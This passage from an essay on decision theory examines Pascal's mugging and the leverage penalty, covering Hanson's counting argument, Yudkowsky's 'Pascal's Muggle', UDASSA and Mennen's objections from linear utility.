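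The prediction about quantum computing is the easiest to test. In his later lecture, Schmidhuber limits it to universal quantum computers of the kind that could break cryptographic codes, and allows that adiabatic machines and machines that simulate other quantum systems may work well. In December 2024, researchers at Google reported that the error rate of an encoded quantum bit fell by about half each time they enlarged the error-correcting code. Large machines depend on this kind of improvement, so the result counts against the prediction. But no publicly known quantum computer has broken a code in practical use, so the prediction remains open in 2026. If such a machine worked, a fake of our universe meant to save computing time would have to reproduce its answers, either by doing the exponentially long computation or by using a shortcut that nobody has found.

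## Priors that penalise influence over many others

In the stranger's story, one passer-by decides the fate of a googolplex people. In a world that large, almost everyone's fate is decided by somebody else, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for the passer-by to be the one deciding. The economist Robin Hanson suggested building this into the prior by reducing a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people one could affect if it were true. This reduction, called the leverage penalty, depends on the passer-by's position in the world, whereas a speed prior depends on how long the world takes to compute.

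### Hanson's counting argument

Yudkowsky develops Hanson's idea in *Pascal's Muggle*. He calls someone solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes runs through at most ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any event. He also assumes that at most ten such events can determine a person's fate. Someone chosen at random from X people then has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for the fate of all X.

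To see why, suppose an arrow runs from each person to everyone whose fate that person settles. If at most k arrows point at any one person, a world of X people has at most kX arrows, so the average person sends out at most k. The fraction of people who send out N or more is therefore at most k/N. For example, a world of a million people with k = 10 has at most ten million arrows, so at most 100 people can each settle the fates of 100,000. Yudkowsky's assumptions amount to k = 100.

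The average doesn't depend on the size of the world. If someone thinks he is equally likely to be anyone in his world, then before he looks around, the expected number of people whose fates he decides is at most k. This is true in every finite world, so it remains true when he averages over worlds with the Solomonoff prior's weights, even though the expected population under that prior is infinite.

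The argument doesn't cover infinite worlds, where nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many people. Yudkowsky comments that if problems arise only with infinity, the problem may be with infinity itself.

### Combining leverage with complexity

Let N(h) be the number of people whom hypothesis h says one can affect, or 1 if there are none. The combined prior gives h the weight

w(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / N(h).

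If an action saves at most N(h) lives under h, the number of lives cancels, as it does under the utility-divided prior, and h adds at most 2^(−K(h)) lives to the action's expected value. In the running case, the 1,000-bit story adds about 10^(−301) of a life. A promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives would add about the same, because that number takes few bits to describe and its size cancels.

The formula is close to a utility-divided prior, but its justification is different. A utility-divided prior reduces a hypothesis's weight because the agent cares about the outcome, while Hanson's argument is that few people can occupy a position of great influence.

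The complexity penalty is still necessary. Suppose the passer-by gives a promise to save N lives a probability of 1/N and applies no other penalty. Every offer then saves one life on average, whatever its size, so in a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle* he happily pays a penny for a promise of N/500 lives. Worse, the stranger might save N lives, or N + 1, or N + 2, and each possibility adds one expected life, so the sum is infinite. Multiplying each term by the complexity penalty, 2^(−K(h)), makes the sum finite.

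### Sharing a world's probability among its inhabitants

Another argument for the leverage penalty starts from the probability of being a particular person. Suppose a planet of 10^30 people holds a lottery with one winner, and on the same day pranksters dressed as lottery officials visit one person in every 10^12. There are 10^18 false visits and one real one, so anyone who finds an official at the door should think the odds are 10^18 to one against having won, even without any special distrust of good luck.

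We can apply the same reasoning to whole worlds. A complete hypothesis has to specify a world and also which person in it is having the experiences. If the program for the world is K bits long and the world has N people, an address for one of them takes log₂ N bits when all addresses are equally long. The pair has weight

2^(−K) × 2^(−log₂ N) = 2^(−K) / N.

The leverage penalty is then part of the ordinary penalty on description length.

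People without influence need addresses too, but usually many addresses fit what they have seen. If n of a world's N people have had exactly the passer-by's experiences so far, the world's weight after he takes those experiences into account is 2^(−K) · n/N. A larger population therefore doesn't reduce a hypothesis's weight if the share of people with his experiences stays the same. The penalty is severe only if the hypothesis puts him in a position that almost nobody shares.

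*Pascal's Muggle* describes a multiverse in which these probabilities would be true frequencies. Every program's world exists and receives a share 2^(−K) of what Yudkowsky calls "magical reality fluid", a name he chose to show his confusion about it. The world's causal nodes, the basic events that influence one another, split this share. This is nearly the same as dividing by computing time, as a speed prior does. A commenter objected that nobody can test whether such a multiverse exists. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't claiming it did. A consistent model shows only that the two penalties don't contradict each other.

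An older proposal, *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005), combines the universal distribution, another name for the Solomonoff prior, with an "absolute self selection assumption", under which people should reason as if their present experience had been drawn at random from all experiences. Finney uses the universal distribution to account for what exists, and he considers this account stronger than his account of what we can know. *Summary of UDASSA*, which credits Dai, Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark among others, uses the distribution to give every pattern of information a measure. If we treat an experience as such a pattern, one way to produce it is to run a program for a world and then a program that finds the brain having that experience.

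Under this proposal, some people have shorter addresses than others. In a finite world, a fixed program could search for the person whose decision affects the most others. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the most influential person's address is at most 10,000 bits long, however many people there are. The leverage penalty on that person then stops growing with N, and the mugging works again. Hanson's argument depends on each person having an equal share of the probability, which the universal distribution doesn't provide.

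Finney's measure can still protect the passer-by if he also values each experience in proportion to its measure. The measures of all experiences add up to at most one, so the total value of any world has an upper limit. The protection then comes from bounded utility, and the stranger's googolplex people matter little because each has so little measure.

### The torn sky and the rejected theory

Yudkowsky's title refers to someone who can't respond to evidence of magic, after the name for non-magical people in the *Harry Potter* books. In his story, a stranger asks a passer-by for five dollars to save a googolplex lives. The passer-by refuses, saying that his chance of affecting so many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap opens in the sky, showing the stranger at a keyboard. The passer-by now accepts that the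 stranger has extraordinary powers but still refuses to believe that the stranger will save a googolplex lives.

No human experience could supply enough evidence to change his mind. Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence a century of sensation could provide at 10^(10^26) to one. His assumptions of a megabit per second and an error rate of at least one in a trillion per bit by themselves give a limit nearer 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. Both figures are negligible beside a googolplex. The chance that the passer-by's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the whole scene is also far greater than one in a googolplex.

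In the second half of the story, the passer-by is at the physics institute where he works, and a colleague, rather than the stranger, brings him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are correct, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. People alive now could prevent this by destroying themselves, so the equations imply that people alive now have influence over a googolplex lives. He tells her that the equations must be wrong. She suggests that her own actions might have no net effect on the future. He answers that only about 100 billion people will have lived before that future begins, so her share of the influence must be at least one part in ten trillion.

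This is a serious objection to a flat rule that nobody can affect a googolplex people. Under the version based on addresses, the physicist could also accept the equations and doubt that he is an early human. If one in 10^30 of the descendants relives an early human life in a simulation, the equations are penalised by a factor of only about 10^30, or 100 bits, which the telescope data could easily outweigh. He would then think he was almost certainly in a simulation. If fewer descendants have such experiences, the penalty on the equations is larger.

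### The penalty in our own universe

The leverage penalty has a modest effect on ordinary claims about the future. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies contain about 10^80 atoms and could support, very roughly, 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, each for no more than a century or so. Their share of those life-centuries is 10^11/10^80, or 10^(−69). After allowing for shared responsibility, he estimates the prior probability of being in their position at around 10^(−68).

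Overcoming that penalty takes about 226 bits of evidence. Looking around a room may provide enough, because if we take appearances at face value, only early humans have experiences like ours. Being one of the 10,000 people who contribute most to saving the future takes only about 23 more bits. Yudkowsky concludes that people who accept the leverage penalty needn't dismiss every claim that they might affect the far future.

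Simulations could weaken the evidence. Suppose that for each real early human, 10^20 simulated people have the same experiences. Each real early human has an average of 10^69 life-centuries at stake, so someone with those experiences should expect to have about 10^49 at stake. The penalty requires only that a person's experiences be at least as rare, according to his own picture of the world, as the influence he thinks he has, so he doesn't have to believe in such simulations for it to apply.

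### Stakes that follow the evidence

A believer in the leverage penalty may behave more sensibly than the passer-by in the story. Suppose he gives the stranger's promise of N lives a prior probability of 1/N, and the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the promise is true. His probability rises to 10^9/N, which makes the expected benefit a billion lives, so he hands over the five dollars. The expected benefit is proportional to the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on the number promised, so it would be the same for 3↑↑↑4 lives as for 3↑↑↑3.

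Counting people gives the same answer. In a world of N people where one person really has this power, suppose a fraction f of the others have the same experiences through dreams, tricks or illness. The odds that the passer-by is one of them are about fN to 1. Paying saves N lives if he is the real one, so the expected number saved is about

N / (fN) = 1/f.

If one person in a billion has such hallucinations, the expected number is a billion.

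This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. If the story takes d more bits to describe than an otherwise similar world without the stranger's powers, the expected number of lives is 2^(−d)/f. With d = 100 and f = 10^(−9), this is about 10^(−21), so the person he asks should keep his money even after the sky opens. The stranger has to provide about as much evidence as the complexity of his story requires, but no further evidence for the size of his promise.

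Yudkowsky finds the reply suspiciously clever. He is uneasy about a person who watches the sky split open and hands over five dollars while maintaining that the chance of doing any good is 10^9/3↑↑↑3. Paying seems reasonable, but what the person saw has still hardly changed the belief that led them to pay.

He himself would refuse at first, but if the sky opened he would rethink the prior and conclude that he had probably been wrong to consider the story so improbable. A person with well-calibrated beliefs shouldn't see ten-billion-to-one evidence for something they had singled out as nearly impossible until they are about ten billion days old. If they see it sooner, the more likely explanation is a mistake in their original estimate.

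The stranger has a good answer to this. By the rules of probability,

P(story) ≥ P(sky opens) × P(story, given that the sky opens).

Suppose the passer-by gives the sky a one-in-a-billion chance of opening and expects that he would then give the story a one-in-a-million chance. His probability for the story must already be at least 10^(−15), more than enough to make him pay for a googolplex lives. Yudkowsky admits that he would be inconsistent and defends this by citing limited computing power. People who can't foresee every consequence of their axioms may give a theorem even odds and then change their minds when someone shows them a key lemma. He says that seeing the evidence could likewise reveal an error in his prior that imagining it can't.

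This is a reasonable account of how people correct mistakes. It is harder to turn into a rule for an agent, because an agent that can predict how it would revise its prior has reason to make the revision now. Yudkowsky considers the combined penalty the best candidate he knows, but he says the procedure for rethinking the prior is not fully specified and calls the whole problem "wide-open".

### Changing the decision instead of the prior

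One writer who replied to Yudkowsky considers the leverage penalty a crude fix and would instead explain the two reactions to the stranger by how a person's decisions affect other people's behaviour. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint. If people also paid anyone who named a large enough number, more strangers would name large numbers, so it makes sense to have a policy of refusing such offers. But someone who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, so paying him doesn't encourage ordinary liars.

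This is good advice for dealing with strangers, but the cost of attracting liars is small and finite. If the passer-by gives the promise a probability of 10^(−301), the expected number of lives still outweighs any number of five-dollar losses on Earth. The writer answers that the policy also affects the other worlds in the story, because similar people there make similar choices. The losses then grow with the stakes. But the comparison now depends on how many people in all those worlds face honest and dishonest strangers, which is the kind of count Hanson's argument was meant to settle.

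*The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle* argues that no penalty on influence is necessary, because the expected utility from any set of possible futures goes to zero as the probability of the set goes to zero, whatever the utility function. The argument uses AIXI's prior. An agent that has received P bits of observations can always explain them with a program that stores all P bits and then does something random. According to the argument, such programs dominate below a probability of about 2^(−P), and they predict chaotic rewards, some hugely positive and others hugely negative, which cancel.

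The principle is false if utility is unbounded. In a St Petersburg gamble, every possible outcome contributes 1 to expected utility, however improbable it is. If utility lies between −A and A, a set of futures with probability p contributes at most A · p. The principle is then true, but it gives no more protection than the bound itself.

The argument about chaos also wrongly assumes that a program must treat the stranger's words as noise. At a megabit per second, one day of experience contains about 86 billion bits. If regularities in the world let a program shorten that record by even 1%, it can add a 1,000-bit story about the stranger and still be about 860 million bits shorter than a program that stores everything. Random gains and losses also don't cancel exactly. The sum of a million independent terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, is typically about 1,000 away from zero, so adding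 more improbable stories can increase the total effect.

### Larger worlds with more copies

The strongest challenge to Hanson's argument comes from people who share its assumption that every life counts equally. The linear utility hypothesis holds that a world's value is proportional to the number of lives in it, or the amount of good experience. In *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Alex Mennen argues that someone with such values can't get a stable answer by counting people, because there is always a larger world to consider.

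Let N be 3↑↑↑3, and suppose all copies of the passer-by make the same choice. Defenders of the penalty describe a world with N copies of him and no honest strangers, where impostors approach a few of the copies. Mennen replies with a larger world in which some strangers are honest, and the defenders answer with an equally large world in which none are.

| Copies of the passer-by | Strangers who approach them | Result if the copies pay |
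|---|---|---|
| N | Impostors only | About N/10^10 copies lose $5 |
| N² | Honest ones approach N copies, each controlling N lives | About N² lives saved |
| N² | Impostors only | About N²/10^10 copies lose $5 |
| N³ | Honest ones approach N² copies, each controlling N lives | About N³ lives saved |

Describing N² or N³ takes only a few more bits than describing N, so the later rows lose little probability while their stakes grow enormously. The passer-by should refuse if he ends the list at a row with impostors and pay if he ends it at a row with honest strangers. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. So linear utility doesn't imply that the passer-by should pay either. Mennen earlier considered only a few salient possibilities and now regards that as a mistake, because the answer depends on which ones are included.

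This result does not contradict the proof that expected influence is at most k, because the two calculations weight worlds differently. Hanson's argument gives each world its usual weight and divides that weight among the inhabitants, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The self-indication assumption instead makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it who could be you, which cancels the division by population. The weights then add up to infinity, because the expected population is infinite, so they cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

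A small bet shows why Mennen thinks linear utility goes with self-indication. A fair coin determines whether a world has one person or two. Everyone can take a bet that pays $1 if there are two people and costs x dollars if there is one. If everyone takes it, the expected total gain is

½ × 2 × $1 − ½ × x = 1 − x/2 dollars,

which is positive as long as x is below 2. Someone who cares about the total should therefore bet at up to 2 to 1 on the two-person world, as if it were twice as probable. Under self-sampling both worlds have probability one half, and each person would stop at even odds.

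In the discussion of *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), Finney similarly separates belief from choice. He considers a case with 91 people in one group and one in the other. He finds it compelling that you are in the larger group, but suggests that you might still ignore that probability and choose according to the outcomes you care about. If this is right, a penalty on beliefs about one's own position may not determine what one should do.

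Linear utility also has consequences that many people reject even when the probabilities are known. In an earlier post, Mennen compared a guaranteed future of 10^100 happy people with a gamble that has a 10% chance of producing 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Under linear utility, the gamble is ten times as good. A reader suggested an extra penalty for extinction, but any fixed penalty becomes negligible once the populations are large enough. The leverage penalty does not help here because the probabilities are given.

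Mennen offers a counterexample to one argument for linear utility, which is that distant events shouldn't change how much a life here matters. Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one. You then learn that a copy of Alice was made moments ago and is travelling safely to another planet. Mennen thinks this is a reason to save Bob, because he has no copy.

Mennen considers linear utility more workable if the universe has a finite measure, so that the weights of all experiences add up to one. Suppose an agent thinks its own measure is about 10^(−100). A stranger who claims to control 3↑↑↑3 times that amount would be claiming more than everything that exists, unless the agent's measure is far smaller than it thought. If the agent gives that possibility a probability below 10^(−100), it turns the stranger down. But such a measure may not exist. In an infinite universe that is the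 same everywhere, no place is easier to point to than any other. If the measure is only a feature of someone's preferences, Mennen sees no reason to care more about an experience in one place than the same experience elsewhere.

### Beings that the count leaves out

The penalty depends on which beings count as people in Hanson's argument. The stranger might offer to save a googolplex songbirds, which can't make offers or decide anyone's fate. If the world has X beings whose welfare matters, only A of them make decisions, and at most k decision-makers can settle any one being's fate, then the average decision-maker can settle up to kX/A fates. That average is enormous when there are a googolplex birds and few decision-makers, so dividing the probability only among decision-makers doesn't prevent the mugging.

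*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises the possibility that this gap is an argument that only agents have moral worth. That argument would be weak, because whether a bird's pain matters doesn't depend on which prior is convenient. The alternative is to include the birds when dividing up the probability. The passer-by then has to treat it as surprising that he isn't a songbird, which some people will find hard to take seriously.

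A stranger could also offer one person a pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as any ordinary one, or threaten to imprison the passer-by himself for 3↑↑↑3 years. A penalty on the number of people affected doesn't help in these cases, because only one person is affected. Yudkowsky's response to the first case, like the defence of the speed prior, was that stronger pleasure needs more computation. This response requires us to count atoms or causal nodes instead of people. A simpler answer works for the imprisonment, which is to count moments of experience. The moment of decision is then one among the vast number in that life, and it gets a correspondingly small share.

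Counting causal nodes has its own side effects. A mind running on a computer with thicker wires may involve more nodes and so get a larger share, although it has the same thoughts. A world with vast empty regions may also lose probability, even if nobody's welfare depends on those regions.

Suppose 20 bystanders overhear the stranger's offer. If the penalty applies only to people who can affect others, the bystanders can believe the stranger while the passer-by can't, even though they all heard the same words. If a bystander then offers to pay on the passer-by's behalf, the probability she assigns to the story falls by a factor of a googolplex. The version based on addresses avoids this, because being beside the one person who can affect so many others is almost as rare as being that person. The bystanders and the passer-by should therefore find the story about equally improbable.

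A comment on *Pascal's Muggle* describes a world in which great influence is common. The stranger runs simulated civilisations one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars, and in return he will keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, so Hanson's penalty is only a factor of a billion, but a googolplex specks are at stake.

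The example violates the assumption that few decisions settle each person's fate, since decisions in up to a googolplex earlier simulations affect each new one. It also requires that people can get enormous numbers of dust specks. If nobody can get more than a billion specks in a lifetime, and each speck results from one refusal, the average person can be responsible for at most a billion specks. The penalty therefore works if there is a limit to what can happen to any one person, even if there is no limit for the world as a whole.

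### Universality and computability

To find N(h), an algorithm has to run the hypothesis under each available action and count the people whose lives turn out differently. It also needs a program that recognises people, but no one has written a precise definition of a person. Even with a definition, the program for a world may never halt.

If we consider only programs that halt, and use 2^(−L) for a program of L bits instead of 2^(−K), the weights are lower semicomputable for the same reason as those of the utility-divided prior. If worlds can continue forever, the count may rise at any time, and each rise lowers the estimated weight. A finite count eventually stops rising, so the weights are still limit-computable. If the count grows without end, the weight falls to zero, as it does for infinite payoffs under the utility-divided prior.

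Every hypothesis with finite influence keeps a positive weight, but the prior loses dominance because it divides the Solomonoff weight of "I can affect N people" by N, and N has no upper limit. The limit on prediction errors rises by log₂ N, as it does under the utility-divided prior. The address-based version loses dominance for the same reason, although it keeps the Solomonoff weights for whole worlds. This version predicts well for a typical inhabitant but badly for someone in a unique position.

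That version also excludes whatever the Solomonoff prior excludes. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, acknowledges that Dai's thought experiment about halting oracles challenges his view. The universal distribution gives halting oracles probability zero, so people should adopt it as a theory of everything that exists only if they are certain that these devices are impossible. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worries that someone will program the assumption into an AI, which would then reject uncomputable phenomena forever, whatever it observed. He still thinks the view could be a step towards a more general account of rationality.

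The choice of which beings to count can matter more than the choice of universal machine. If a world has a million animals for every person, counting the animals adds about 20 bits to each address, roughly the length of a short translator between machines. But a hypothesis can contain any number of beings that a given rule leaves out, so people who disagree only about whether songbirds count can disagree about the stranger as much as the songbird lover and her neighbour did.
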